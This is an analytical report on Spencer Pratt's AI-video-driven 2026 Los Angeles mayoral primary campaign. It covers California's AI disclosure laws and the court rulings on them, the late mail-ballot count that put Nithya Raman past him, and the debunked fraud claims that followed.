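Neither of Pratt's main rivals made comparable AI videos, as far as the Miami Herald could tell. The day after the Batman video appeared, Bass's spokesperson Alex Stack contrasted Pratt's "AI slop" with her record on homelessness, crime and housing. Her campaign later told the local station FOX 11 that Pratt was "doing his best Trump impression" (*Spencer Pratt reposting AI-generated videos during LA mayoral race*). About 70% of the city's voters had chosen Harris over Trump in 2024, so this was probably a more damaging charge than bad taste.

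Bass told CNN that the videos were "absolutely 150% fiction" and objected to the scene in which residents pelt her with tomatoes. She argued that hateful messages can provoke unstable people and put others in danger. She was describing a pattern across several videos, which also cast her as Darth Vader and Hitler, but throwing tomatoes is a mild form of violence and her complaint was easy to mock. Pratt answered that her concern was "the funniest thing I've ever heard", coming from the mayor he blamed for the fire. Women's March Action, an advocacy group that had endorsed Bass, called a press conference to condemn what it described as racist, misogynistic and violent tactics.

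Bass's advertising was more conventional. In her main television spot, she spoke to the camera and listed her accomplishments, including "the first two-year drop in homelessness ever", according to Washington Monthly's *The Defeat of Spencer Pratt Is a Defeat of AI Slop* (2026). Scher thought this undercut Pratt's picture of a city overrun by homeless people. Weigel was less sure that statistics could do that. He compared Bass's position to Hillary Clinton's in 2016, when her message that America was already great failed against a reality television star who talked about what was going wrong. He thought emotion beats data when voters do not feel what the data show.

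Raman's ad shortly before the primary dealt with homelessness and the mishandling of the Palisades Fire, two of Pratt's main subjects, without his mocking style. It ended with the words "No AI was used in the making of this video." The line let her criticize Pratt without naming him, which suited a candidate competing with him for voters tired of Bass.

Raman, who needed to keep Pratt out of second place, also accused Bass of "boosting" him to get an easier opponent in November. Bass denied it, though Weigel did not find the denial very credible. If Raman was right, attention for Pratt was part of what Bass's side wanted, so it makes little sense to judge all the criticism of him by whether it reduced his audience.

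The unions' advertising shows how hard it was to attack Pratt without helping him. The county's federation of labor sponsored an ad listing things that he supported or opposed. The Daily Wire's *Leftist Ad Tries To Make Spencer Pratt Look Bad, Fails Miserably* told its conservative readers that the list made him sound reasonable. Shapiro, who had been sharing Pratt's posts, co-founded the Daily Wire. Pratt's allies could therefore share the unions' ad to support him.

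### The objection from Hollywood

Raman's most pointed criticism was about jobs. In a statement that several outlets carried, she said that AI was devastating employment in Hollywood and that Pratt was "amplifying the very technology replacing the workers he claims to care about". She added that film and television professionals had made her own videos. The criticism had particular force because Pratt was campaigning as the defender of a declining Los Angeles, and the city's best-known industry was part of that decline.

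Steve Caplan, who teaches political advertising at the University of Southern California, told Ede-Osifo that Hollywood workers might bristle at a candidate who promoted AI. Meghan Daum, who supported Pratt, thought the videos could put off voters in a town where so many film workers had lost jobs to the technology. Weigel wrote that Democrats were more conflicted than Republicans about using AI imagery in campaigns because it was putting their neighbors out of business.

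The argument has some weak points. Los Angeles was also losing film work because productions were moving elsewhere, and Raman did not separate the two causes in her statement. The Pratt videos themselves probably didn't put anyone out of work, since nobody would have paid to film most of them. Raman's better point was that Pratt was endorsing the software. A candidate who shares these videos with a million followers is advertising what it can do, and studios can use it to make films with fewer people.

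It is unclear how many film workers agreed with her. The public heard the objection from a rival candidate, a columnist and a few outside observers. The Los Angeles Times, Ede-Osifo and Weigel all discussed the effect on Hollywood, but none quoted a film union on the videos. Many film workers had an obvious reason to object, but there is no good evidence that they did so as a group.

### Should they have competed online?

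Dan Cassino, who studies masculinity and politics at Fairleigh Dickinson University, thought Pratt's rivals were probably wise not to copy him. He told Michigan Public that they were following a "Rose Garden strategy", a term for incumbents who stay at the White House and look presidential while their challengers try to get attention. Cassino said Pratt was "more chronically online than they are" and had fans who made videos for him. Bass and Raman had neither advantage, so similar videos from them would have looked inauthentic.

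Cassino's argument is stronger against making rival superhero videos than against competing with Pratt online. Bonin gave two examples of politicians on the left who had done well there with ordinary material. Zohran Mamdani posted many videos of himself on Instagram and TikTok during his successful campaign for mayor of New York. Kenneth Mejia, the Los Angeles city controller, featured his two corgis on billboards and in videos during his winning 2022 campaign. Neither relied on AI or insults. But both men were comfortable with the format, and Bass, a cautious politician in her seventies with a record to defend, would have had trouble imitating them, though Raman might have managed it.

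Cassino saw the videos as a way for Pratt to reach young men, as Trump had done in 2024. He pointed to the podcaster Joe Rogan's endorsement as a sign of Pratt's standing with that audience. He also said that a vote for Pratt counts even if the voter chose him because he is funny.

Steve Bannon, who admired Pratt's "warrior mentality", was more worried about the AI videos than Cassino was. "He's one inch away from jumping the shark," Bannon told Michigan Public, using a television expression for a show that resorts to stunts after running out of ideas. He found the videos entertaining, but thought they could make the race seem trivial to voters who already saw too much AI junk online. Bannon is a longtime critic of Silicon Valley and not a neutral judge of AI, but he had no reason to want Pratt to fail. His warning was about overuse, so by his standard the Batman video may have been fine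 and the Thanos one a mistake.

Pratt could not easily have taken the advice. He could have stopped reposting the videos, but their makers did not work for him and had their own reasons to continue. Much of the videos' audience also liked Pratt for being the sort of candidate many Los Angeles Democrats would never support. Bannon said he would endorse Pratt, except that he did not want to "hurt his chances of winning in LA".

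## Did the law require the videos to be labelled?

California law probably required an AI label on only one of the well-known videos, the mock Bass attack ad that Pratt's campaign appears to have made. The state's labeling rule applies to political committees, and a supporter who makes videos in his own time is usually not one. No regulator is known to have ruled on any of the videos.

### What the rule requires

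The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) requires a political committee that creates, originally publishes or originally distributes an ad with certain kinds of AI-made pictures, sound or video to include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 17, 2024. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Assembly Bill requiring electoral advertisements using AI-generated or substantially altered content*.

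Legally, a "committee" includes a candidate's campaign organization and any person or group whose political fundraising or spending passes a set amount. That amount is $1,000 in a calendar year for anyone spending independently of a campaign. The rule also covers only paid advertisements, as Bainbridge and Norton (2026) explain in *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*. Both are lawyers at the California Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces the state's campaign disclosure rules.

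The committee must label material created entirely by AI if it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic". It must label real material altered with AI if the change would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of it. Cropping, color edits and cosmetic touch-ups don't require a label. An early draft of the bill was much broader, and legislators narrowed it partly because they worried that a camera's AI autofocus could make a label necessary.

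The FPPC can fine a committee up to $5,000 per violation or ask a court to order it to comply, but breaking the rule is not a misdemeanor. Pratt's campaign spent $3.74 million on the primary, so the maximum fine for one violation would have been about 0.13% of that.

### Applying the rule to Pratt's videos

The law did not require Curran to label the Batman video when he posted it on his own account, as long as no committee was behind it. Even a committee probably would not have had to label it, since hardly anyone could have mistaken it for real footage. Mindy Romero, who runs the nonpartisan Center for Inclusive Democracy, told CBS News, "As far as we know, Spencer Pratt is not Batman." Tab Berg, a Republican strategist, called the video "exactly what AI should be" because it wasn't meant to fool voters. He was more worried about operatives who change the words of real officials.

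Some of the other supporter-made videos look more realistic. Someone scrolling past the Pilates class video could easily mistake the four women for real actors. The video of Bass listing her accomplishments as she walks past burning buildings shows a real mayor saying things she never said, which is closer to what worried Berg. A committee that made either video might well have had to label it, but the supporters didn't have to, however realistic the video was, because they weren't a committee.

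Pratt's reposts probably did not need labels either. The law covers a committee that "originally" publishes or distributes an ad, and Curran had already published the Batman video when Pratt shared it. So a campaign can share an unlabeled AI video with more than a million followers if someone else posts it first. This would be less certain if the campaign had also paid to promote the video, because it would then have been buying advertising, even though it had neither made the video nor published it first.

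The mock Bass ad is harder to excuse because, as Washington Monthly reported, its only AI notice was in Pratt's reply. If the campaign did make the ad, whether it broke the rule depends on whether the video looked authentic and whether a notice in a reply was enough.

Few people would believe that Bass had released an ad urging voters to stick with her while houses burned, but a viewer who got the joke could still think the furious man was a real actor who had been filmed. The law concerns the video's authenticity, so the more natural reading is that the ad needed a label. Pratt's campaign could have argued that legislators were targeting deception and that this video deceived nobody about Bass or the fire. That argument is reasonable, and the legislative history gives it some support.

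The reply is a weaker defense because the law requires the ad itself to include the label, in a "clear and conspicuous manner". A reply is a separate post, and people who see the video through a repost or on television may never see it. The law lets some committees put their disclosures in the header image of the account that posts an ad, but it has no similar option for replies. The campaign's best argument would have been that the provision on candidates' own social media posts sets out how to display the notice of who paid but does not mention the AI label. Even so, the basic duty to include the label remains.

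The California Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) has since made the test clearer, though too late for the primary. On August 20 its members voted 4–0 to adopt a new regulation, according to the FPPC's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2026). The text they voted on, the FPPC's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), treats AI media as falsely authentic if they show an identifiable person saying or doing something that the person did not say or do, or if they realistically depict something that never existed or happened. Obvious animations and cartoons are exempt.

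The realistic man and girl in the mock ad seem to fit the second description. Read literally, the first would also cover the Batman video if a committee had made it, because Bass is identifiable and the video shows her presiding over a ballroom in the Joker's makeup, which she never did. But Adam Silver, who chairs the FPPC, told the meeting that the test is whether the ad as a whole would mislead a reasonable person about the authenticity of the media. The committee's intentions do not matter. Under Silver's test, the Batman video would not need a label, and the mock ad would still be a close call.

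Zachary Norton, who co-wrote the memo, told the members that an AI image of the State Capitol needs no label by itself, but one of the Capitol on fire does if the ad presents the fire as real. An AI voice that nobody could identify also needs no label by itself, but it could need one if the ad passed it off as the voice of an actual local business owner. Sonoiki's invented voters fall somewhere between these cases, and a campaign that made similar videos today would be wise to label them.

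### When a fan's video becomes a contribution

Money spent on a supporter's video can also count as a campaign contribution. California's Political Reform Act generally treats a payment as a contribution if it is made at the candidate's behest, which includes payments made at the campaign's request or in coordination with it. Volunteers' unpaid work is not a contribution, so Curran could have spent a week of his own time on a video, even after talking to Pratt's staff, without giving the campaign anything it had to report.

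If the campaign had asked for the video, Curran's expenses would have counted toward the city's $1,800 limit on donations. The software bill was probably well within that limit, but a professional filmmaker's fee could easily exceed it. If a wealthy supporter had paid Curran at the campaign's request, the payment would have counted as that supporter's contribution. A supporter who paid him without coordinating with the campaign would have faced no contribution limit, but could have become a committee with disclosure duties by spending $1,000.

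This is why it matters legally who financed "LA Is Worth Saving" and whether the campaign coordinated with any of the makers. Both questions remain unanswered. Pratt's reposts don't settle them, since a candidate can share a video he had no part in making or financing. Sonoiki's account of how he came to make his videos describes ordinary volunteer work.

### What the regulator did

In May 2026, CBS News reported that the California Fair Political Practices Commission had received allegations about the misuse of AI in politics but had issued no formal violations. The commission had asked lawmakers for more money to help identify AI-made ads. A panel of experts it convened in 2025 concluded that no detection method was perfect and that enforcement would need human investigators as well as software.

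Complaints about unlabelled ads with AI-altered images led to the August regulation. Bainbridge and Norton do not name the campaigns involved. Their colleagues asked ethics commission staff in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego about the proposal after the FPPC first discussed it on May 14. Staff generally said they had not yet had specific problems with AI labels, so the mock Bass ad does not seem to have become an active case in Los Angeles. There appears to be no public complaint or ruling about Pratt's videos at the state or city level.

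A complaint could still exist, because the FPPC does not announce each one and had received 1,052 on all subjects by its August meeting. Its enforcement chief said complaints were rising partly because people were using AI to write them. In August the FPPC also amended its recordkeeping rules. A committee that puts a real photograph or recording into an AI system to make an ad that needs a label must now keep the original file, including its metadata. Investigators can then compare the original with the ad without relying on detection software.

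### Two broader laws, and why they failed

California had tried to go much further than AB 2355 with two other bills, which Newsom signed on the same day. He signed them after a dispute over a mock campaign ad that Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, had posted in July 2024 with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Musk shared the ad, and Newsom denounced it. Kohls sued minutes after the signing, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers.

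AB 2839 would have applied to ordinary people. It prohibited "materially deceptive" media that showed a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, if the media were likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received such material could sue, and could seek damages even from someone who had only republished it. A law like that could have covered Pratt's reposts if the videos had been deceptive enough. AB 2839 let satirists post deceptive media if they added a label, but Kohls's lawyers said the required label was too large to fit on his videos.

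Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down on August 29, 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that deepfakes can threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them, citing as an example robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's urged people not to vote. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and Mendez found that this one did not.

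AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate and left alone fakes that helped one. Under its terms, a false video of Bass accepting a bribe would have been illegal, and an equally false one of her carrying a child out of the fire would not. Mendez also objected that the law let almost anyone sue, including people whom the video had not harmed. The state could have confined it to lies about when and where to vote, or let only injured candidates bring cases. Defamation and copyright law already gave some people a remedy. (Copyright may be the more serious risk for videos full of Batman and Darth Vader, though it would be a film studio that sued, not Bass.)

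The First Amendment strongly protects satire, and Mendez noted that it often protects even deliberate falsehoods. He rejected the argument that satirists could just add a label, because a label would "kill the joke". Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) summarized his view that the law both censored and compelled speech. He also found the law too vague. Kohls's lawyers say that California could not tell the court whether the Harris video that started the dispute broke the law.

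The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to respond within 36 hours when users reported deceptive election media, and then to remove or label whatever met the bill's definition. Mendez struck it down earlier the same month, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* notes that he declined to rule on the free-speech arguments.

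In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The state argues that platforms complying with AB 2655 would not be acting as publishers, because the law leaves them no choice about what to remove. X Corp. replies in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that Section 230 forbids the state from taking away that choice. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

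A victory for the state might change little in a race like Pratt's. AB 2655 defines a candidate as someone running for president, Congress or certain state offices, which leaves out mayors. Bass might have counted as an "elected official", which the law does not define, but the law would still not have covered the Batman video because it does not look authentic.

Nobody seems to have challenged AB 2355 in court. Bainbridge and Norton presume this is because it bans no speech and puts no duties on platforms. A campaign fined over a satirical ad could still use the "kill the joke" argument, but it would probably have a harder time than Kohls did, because the label is short, only committees have to use it, and courts have long accepted rules requiring political ads to disclose who paid for them.

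### What X did about AI videos

X, like Twitter before it, has had a policy against synthetic media that could deceive people and cause harm, with some room for satire. The policy doesn't cover obvious fantasy like the Batman video. X was unlikely to enforce it strictly against Pratt's supporters anyway, because the platform's owner was sharing Pratt's posts.

X also has Community Notes, which lets users write corrections and context that can appear under a post. The plaintiffs' expert in the Kohls case cited it as a working alternative to censorship. California's expert replied that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to keep pace, but Mendez thought the state had not proved that alternatives would fail. However, people who see the video on television or another platform won't see the note.

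### Would labels have been a good idea?

One argument for labels is that people trust recordings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Political advertisements* (2024) called audio, video and photographs "powerful evidence of what truly took place". Bainbridge and Norton write that people tend to overestimate their ability to spot AI-made media, which makes them easier to fool. A label costs little and doesn't stop the ad from running. Some supporters want labels on jokes too. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) defended AB 2839, including its disclaimers on AI satire.

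Opponents doubt that the danger is real. The Babylon Bee, a satire site, and its fellow plaintiffs told the Ninth Circuit that California had not proved that the material it targets ever deceived "a single voter". The New Hampshire robocalls make that hard to accept about deepfakes in general, but no one has shown that the Pratt videos deceived voters. *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, a WSJ Free Expression opinion piece, also questions the timing, since two California Democrats were backing new federal limits on AI ads just as such videos were helping Republicans in their state. The Democrats' bill would amend the law on federal campaigns, so it would not cover a mayor's race.

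In an August *Q&A* with Campaigns & Elections, FPPC chair Silver said that transparency came first in campaigns, but acknowledged that a label becomes "an intermediary" between the campaign and the voter and can make some people trust the message less. Silver also warned that if every ad with a trace of AI carried a label, the public would start to ignore the labels.

Viewers already knew that most of the Pratt videos were made with AI, so an AI label would have given them no new information. Viewers and reporters were more often confused about who had made the videos, which an AI label doesn't show. A "not made by the Pratt campaign" notice would have addressed Meghan Daum's worry that undecided voters would blame the candidate for his fans' work.

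Paid promotion is hidden in a similar way. Silver worried about campaigns paying agencies to post thousands of clips at once, so that the clips look like a spontaneous trend and the platform shows them to more people. Silver did not accuse Pratt of this, though Pratt did have a large group of clippers. California already requires paid influencers to disclose that they are promoting a candidate, but the FPPC could not punish influencers who ignored the rule, only committees that had failed to tell them about it. A bill to close that gap, AB 1130, cleared a Senate committee in August, more than two months after the primary.

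## How did Pratt lose?

Pratt ended election night in second place, more than eight points ahead of Nithya Raman and apparently on his way to a runoff against Karen Bass. Over the following days the county counted the remaining ballots, mostly mail ballots, and Raman won about twice as many of those votes as Pratt did. She passed him on June 7, and he finished third.

### The count

Pratt was second when the first results came out at 8:15 p.m. on June 2. By the end of the night he had 30% to Raman's 22%, and Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LA mayoral primary* (2026) described him as Bass's likely opponent. KFI AM 640's *Pratt On Track to Face Off Incumbent Bass* (2026) did the same on Wednesday, though Raman had by then cut his lead by about 3,000 votes. The Associated Press (AP) initially called only Bass's place in the runoff and left the second spot open, according to PBS News.

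Raman moved ahead of Pratt on Sunday, June 7, after what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called a surge in the vote count. The AP projected the next day that she would advance. Haskell reported that officials had counted about 93% of the vote by then and that she led Pratt by almost 22,000 votes. The first two rows of the table use figures that McCullough (2026) compiled for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *No, Spencer Pratt didn’t get zero votes*.

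| Count | Bass | Pratt | Raman | Pratt's lead over Raman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2, 8:15 p.m. | 117,579 | 86,323 | 61,949 | 24,374 |
| June 2, 8:35 p.m. | 130,429 | 108,193 | 71,470 | 36,723 |
| End of election night | 172,720 | 151,149 | 110,848 | 40,301 |
| June 3 | 183,701 | 157,116 | 119,809 | 37,307 |
| June 8 | 275,992 | 207,757 | 229,576 | −21,819 |
| Final | 292,593 | 217,977 | 247,781 | −29,804 |

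The county certified the results on June 26, according to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Certified Election Results for the 2026 Statewide Direct Primary Election* (2026). Pratt finished third with 25.5% of just under 854,000 votes for mayor, behind Bass with 34.3% and Raman with 29.0%. About 39% of the city's registered voters cast a ballot.

Pratt missed second place by 29,804 votes, or 3.5 points. To close that gap, he needed about 14,900 of Raman's voters to choose him instead, or twice that many new supporters. Adam Miller came fourth with 30,008 votes. If Miller had not run, Pratt would have needed more than 99% of those votes to reach the runoff, with none of the rest going to Raman. Voters did not list second choices, so there is no way to tell how Miller's voters would have split, or how the 25,220 people who voted for Rae Huang would have. Huang ran on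 the left and may have taken votes from Raman.

### Why the late ballots were different

California sends a ballot to every registered voter with a mailing address, and most people return it by mail. More than 80% of voters did so in a 2025 statewide special election, according to Poynter (2026). A mailed ballot generally counts if it is postmarked by Election Day and arrives within seven days, so a county cannot finish counting until at least a week after the polls close. Election workers also compare the signature on each envelope with the voter's records. They wait until after election night to process provisional ballots, which come from people whose eligibility they still have to check.

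Counting ballots takes a long time in a county as large as Los Angeles. The county had counted 1,318,466 ballots by the end of election night, according to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Semi-Final Results Announced for the 2026 Statewide Direct Primary Election* (2026). The final total was 2,227,461, so about 41% of the ballots were counted later. The county was still adding ballots on June 24, when the registrar's *Twelfth Post-Election Night Ballot Count Update* (2026) reported another 2,252. State law gave counties until July 3 to report their final results.

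Pratt did much better among people who voted in person than among those who voted by mail, according to the Los Angeles County Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Final Official Statement of Votes Cast by Community* (2026). He came first among in-person voters, with 60,616 votes, or 38%. By mail he came third, with 23%, behind Bass at 36% and Raman at 30%. Just over four-fifths of the city's ballots came by mail.

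But the difference between mail and in-person voting explains only part of Raman's comeback. Pratt led Raman 28% to 20% in the 8:15 p.m. results, which probably consisted mostly of mail ballots that had arrived before Election Day. Among the votes added after election night, Raman had about 38%, Bass 34% and Pratt 19%. So people who mailed their ballots late seem to have voted very differently from people who mailed them early.

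Age is a likely reason, since younger people tend to return their ballots later and young renters were a core part of Raman's support. Some Democrats who were unhappy with Bass may also have waited until the last days to decide between her and Raman. Republican leads often shrink as counting continues, a pattern known as a "red mirage". The conservative Washington Examiner's *Voter fraud or a ‘red mirage’?* (2026) made this point on the day of the AP's projection, when Pratt's supporters were already alleging that the vote was rigged.

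The same article noted that Pratt seemed to have focused on national media instead of grassroots campaigning in the closing stages. Kaivan Shroff, a media commentator, made a similar criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt’s Los Angeles mayoral run ends in defeat* (2026), calling it a "viral, hype-driven campaign" that had never built the organization it needed to reach the top two. In an election with so much mail voting, volunteers can contact supporters who still have their ballots and press them to vote, which a video on X does less reliably. A better organization might have won Pratt some of the votes he was missing, but there is no good measure of how his compared with Raman's.

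### Where Pratt was strong

Pratt's best areas were the west San Fernando Valley and the wealthier parts of the Westside. He won 39% in Council District 12, which includes Chatsworth, Granada Hills and Porter Ranch, according to *Who loved Bass, Raman and Pratt the most?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times newsletter. He won nearly 37% in District 3, around Woodland Hills and Canoga Park. He also narrowly came first in District 5 on the Westside, with 30.7% to Raman's 30.6%. Precinct maps showed him well ahead in Brentwood and strong in Bel-Air and Pacific Palisades.

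These numbers were enough to win a district with many candidates running, but even in Pratt's best district, District 12, 61% of voters chose someone else.

The Los Angeles Times' precinct analysis, *L.A. divided* (2026), found that Pratt did well in many neighborhoods that had supported Rick Caruso in 2022. Bass dominated South Los Angeles and did well in the central Valley, from Van Nuys to Arleta. Raman was strongest in Echo Park and other areas with many renters, and she won progressive neighborhoods that Bass had won in 2022. The analysis covered an estimated 62% of the ballots, so it probably somewhat overstated Pratt's support.

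Pratt did badly in Latino neighborhoods. Of the 43 neighborhoods with a Latino majority, Bass won 35, Raman won seven and Pratt won only Harbor City, according to a Los Angeles Times analysis that the Miami Herald carried. Bass even won Pacoima, Arleta and Sylmar, Valley neighborhoods where Caruso had come first in the 2022 primary. The complaints about crime and encampments that worked for Pratt in Woodland Hills did not help him much in the eastern Valley.

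Bass came second in most of the precincts Pratt won on the Westside and in the west Valley (CalMatters, 2026), even though Pratt had campaigned on anger at City Hall and at her in particular. The voters there who did not want Pratt may have been too moderate for Raman. CalMatters thought this could limit Raman in a runoff, where Bass would be the more conservative candidate.

### The fraud claims

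By June 4, while Pratt was still second, Trump was accusing Democrats of cheating in California. After Pratt fell to third, Trump wrote, "No way this could have happened. Rigged Election!" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Pratt at times repeated such claims, and so did Elon Musk, Benny Johnson and others who had promoted his videos.

The most popular claim was that an election-night batch of about 24,000 ballots contained no votes for Pratt. "They're not even trying to hide the fraud anymore," Musk wrote. The Miami Herald's *How a simple mix-up fueled false conspiracies about LA vote count* (2026), a reprinted Los Angeles Times story, traces the mistake to the AP, whose software collects results from the county's website and passes them to news organizations.

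At about 8:35 p.m. the county posted 48,433 new votes for mayor. The AP's software picked up one group of candidates first, including Bass and Raman, and a second group, including Pratt, about a minute later. In between, news sites showed 24,834 new votes and none for Pratt, and people took screenshots as supposed proof of fraud. Far fewer people noticed the next update, which had votes for Pratt and none for Bass or Raman. Pratt received 21,870 of the county's new votes, or 45%, more than any other candidate.

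Several people checked the claim independently. Michael Sanchez, a spokesman for the county registrar, said Pratt had gained votes in every update. Justin Grimmer, a Stanford political scientist who studies allegations of election fraud, downloaded the data feed and found that the two halves of the update were 41 seconds apart. Bill Essayli, the Trump appointee who runs the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, reviewed the county's records and wrote, "Each candidate received votes in every update." His statement is especially hard for Pratt's supporters to dismiss because Trump had said that Essayli's office was investigating the election.

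Another false rumor was that Raman had already conceded. C-SPAN, the public affairs network, had titled her June 2 speech "concession speech". In the speech, she said that the night might not bring the results her campaign wanted, but that officials were still counting votes.

Pratt blamed his loss on homeless voters. On June 7 he suggested that 43,000 homeless people, roughly the city's entire homeless population, had improperly voted for Raman. For Miami Herald's *Unfounded claims of homeless voter fraud roil LA* (2026), another Los Angeles Times story, reporters interviewed 20 residents of Skid Row, the downtown area with the country's largest concentration of homeless people. None said they had been offered money to vote for a particular candidate, and most said they had not voted. Johnson had said that Raman was winning Skid Row, but preliminary precinct results showed Bass ahead there.

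A TikTok account called laneedsspencerpratt posted interviews with three people who said someone had paid them a few dollars to vote for Bass. County officials replied that one of them was registered in Inglewood, a separate city, and that there was no evidence she had sold her vote. Even if the story were true, it would not explain Pratt's defeat, because Bass was first throughout the count and buying votes for her would not have moved Raman past Pratt.

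A different crime had in fact taken place on Skid Row. In May, the Justice Department announced that a woman from Marina del Rey had admitted to paying people on Skid Row to register to vote. She wanted them to sign ballot petitions because her pay depended on how many signatures she collected. She sometimes gave her former address for people who had none, so their ballots could have gone there. That is a weakness in the system, but anyone who tried to use such a ballot would still have had to match the voter's signature.

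The California Post, which had endorsed Pratt, reported that 1,160 people were registered at the Midnight Mission, a shelter it said had 120 beds. It also reported that Essayli would investigate, though a spokesperson for the US attorney's office declined to comment. The mission said it had 296 beds, served 500 to 1,000 people at each meal, and let people living on the street receive mail there. California lets homeless people register where they spend most of their time, so a shelter can legitimately have many more registered voters than beds.

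Any fraud would also have had to be very large. Rick Hasen, an election law professor at UCLA, told the Times that individual allegations deserved investigation, but that paying tens of thousands of people to vote would be expensive and risky. He thought the simplest explanation for Pratt's third-place finish was that Los Angeles has far fewer Republicans than Democrats. Raman had also been gaining on Pratt since the day after the election, which is consistent with an ordinary count.

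### After the count

On June 5, while he was still ahead of Raman, Pratt posted photos of himself outside city hall with the word "Patience", Blood and Bahr reported. Six days later, with nearly all the votes in, he asked online whether officials had finished counting.

Pratt came close to conceding on June 12, in a video titled "Save LA — Phase III". Over gospel music, he said the campaign part of his mission to save the city was "coming to a close" (Macke, 2026, *Spencer Pratt Declares 'War' on Political Rivals, Corruption*). He called Bass and Raman "two morons" and said voters now had to choose between "dumb and dumber". Observers took this as a concession. He also said he would stay in Los Angeles, despite an earlier promise to leave if he lost.

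Matt Klink, a California political strategist, told the Washington Examiner that the next 90 days would show whether Pratt wanted a lasting role in the city's politics. In August, Pratt met President Trump at Trump's Los Angeles golf club. He then announced that they were working on a 25% federal tax credit for film production (Simpson, 2026, *Spencer Pratt Details ‘Working’ With President Donald Trump to ‘Bring Back Hollywood’*). Pratt had denied being part of MAGA during the May debate, but he now thanked Trump for his "remarkable generosity".

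Raman beat Bass in the runoff on November 3 by 617,168 votes to 506,099, or 54.9% to 45.1%. Bass was the first sitting mayor to lose in 21 years. Her allies may have hoped to face Pratt because he would be easier to beat, but Raman, a much harder opponent, advanced on late ballots in June. Although Pratt had blamed Bass for the fire, she still won all three precincts in Pacific Palisades, where his campaign began, by wide margins over Raman, a democratic socialist.

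## Did the AI videos win or lose Pratt votes?

About a quarter of decided voters supported Pratt just before the Batman video came out, and he received about a quarter of the vote four weeks later. The AI videos were not enough to get him into the runoff. Nobody knows whether they gained or lost him votes, because nobody measured their effect on eligible Los Angeles voters.

Bill Scher was more confident. On June 9, the day after the AP projected that Raman would advance, he wrote in Washington Monthly, "AI videos did not give Pratt a boost, just the opposite." He gave four reasons:

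- Pratt did much worse than Rick Caruso, who won 36% in the 2022 primary.
- Both candidates who reached the runoff had avoided AI.
- Most Americans are concerned about AI, so an ad that uses it is likely to make them suspicious.
- AI video still looks fake, and voters may conclude that a city is in decent shape if a candidate needs fakery to make it look bad.

Scher acknowledged that one mayoral campaign is too little data for sweeping conclusions about AI ads. That caveat applies to other campaigns, but his claim about Pratt's votes still needs evidence, and it depends mostly on the comparison with Caruso.

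### Was Caruso a fair comparison?

Pratt stood at 26% when Scher wrote, ten points below Caruso, though he had done well in some of the same places, especially the wealthy Westside. If he was drawing on the same voters, he failed to win some of those Caruso had won. The AI videos may not be the reason, since the two candidates differed in much more than their use of AI.

Scher calls Caruso a Republican, but Caruso had become a Democrat before the 2022 election. A moderate Democrat worried about crime could vote for him without crossing party lines, while voting for Pratt in 2026 meant choosing a registered Republican whom Trump had just praised.

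Caruso also had far more money than Pratt and used some of it to build a local organization. Shortly before the 2022 runoff, one observer told the Los Angeles Times (2022) that it was probably "the most robust field campaign we have ever seen" in a mayor's race.

No incumbent ran in 2022, and several candidates, including city councilman Joe Buscaino, dropped out and endorsed Caruso before the primary. Caruso was the obvious choice for voters who didn't want Bass and weren't on the left. In 2026, voters who were tired of Bass could choose Pratt or Raman, and more of them chose Raman.

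Turnout differed too, rising from about 646,000 mayoral voters in June 2022 to nearly 854,000 in June 2026. Pratt's 217,977 votes were only 6% fewer than Caruso's 232,490, but a much smaller share of the total. The additional voters were probably younger and more Democratic than the people who vote in every primary. IVN's *NEW POLL* (2026) provides some evidence against this, reporting in May that Pratt narrowly led a three-way race among general-election voters, a larger group than the primary electorate.

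Scher's method also gives an implausible result for Bass, who made no AI videos. Her share of the primary vote fell almost nine points, from 43.1% in 2022 to 34.3% in 2026. By the same reasoning, avoiding AI lost her nearly as much support as using it lost Pratt. Her four years as mayor, including during the fire, better explain the drop. Pratt's shortfall also has ordinary explanations, starting with his party.

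### How well should a Republican have done?

Trump's 2024 result is a better benchmark than Caruso's. About 70% of the city's voters chose Harris that year, so Trump must have received less than 30%. *May LA Mayoral Primary Polling Memo* (2026), from Abundance Network, an advocacy group that hired the pollster Tavern Research, gives a rough figure for likely mayoral primary voters. Among those who had voted in 2024, 25% said they had chosen Trump and 74% Harris.

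Pratt won 25.5%, about as much as expected for a Republican, so there is no sign that the AI videos lost or won him many votes. The match between his result and the expected share could be partly luck, because the poll had a margin of error of 6.1 points and people do not always report their past votes accurately. Trump also had one serious opponent, while Pratt shared the ballot with 13 others.

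Pratt gained Republican support during the race. In March, Emerson College Polling found that 29% of the city's Republicans supported him and 37% were undecided. By Emerson's May poll, he had just over 61% of Republicans and nearly half of independents, according to the Miami Herald's *Poll finds Karen Bass ahead in LA mayor's race* (2026). Each poll probably included only about 50 Republicans, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the increase is large.

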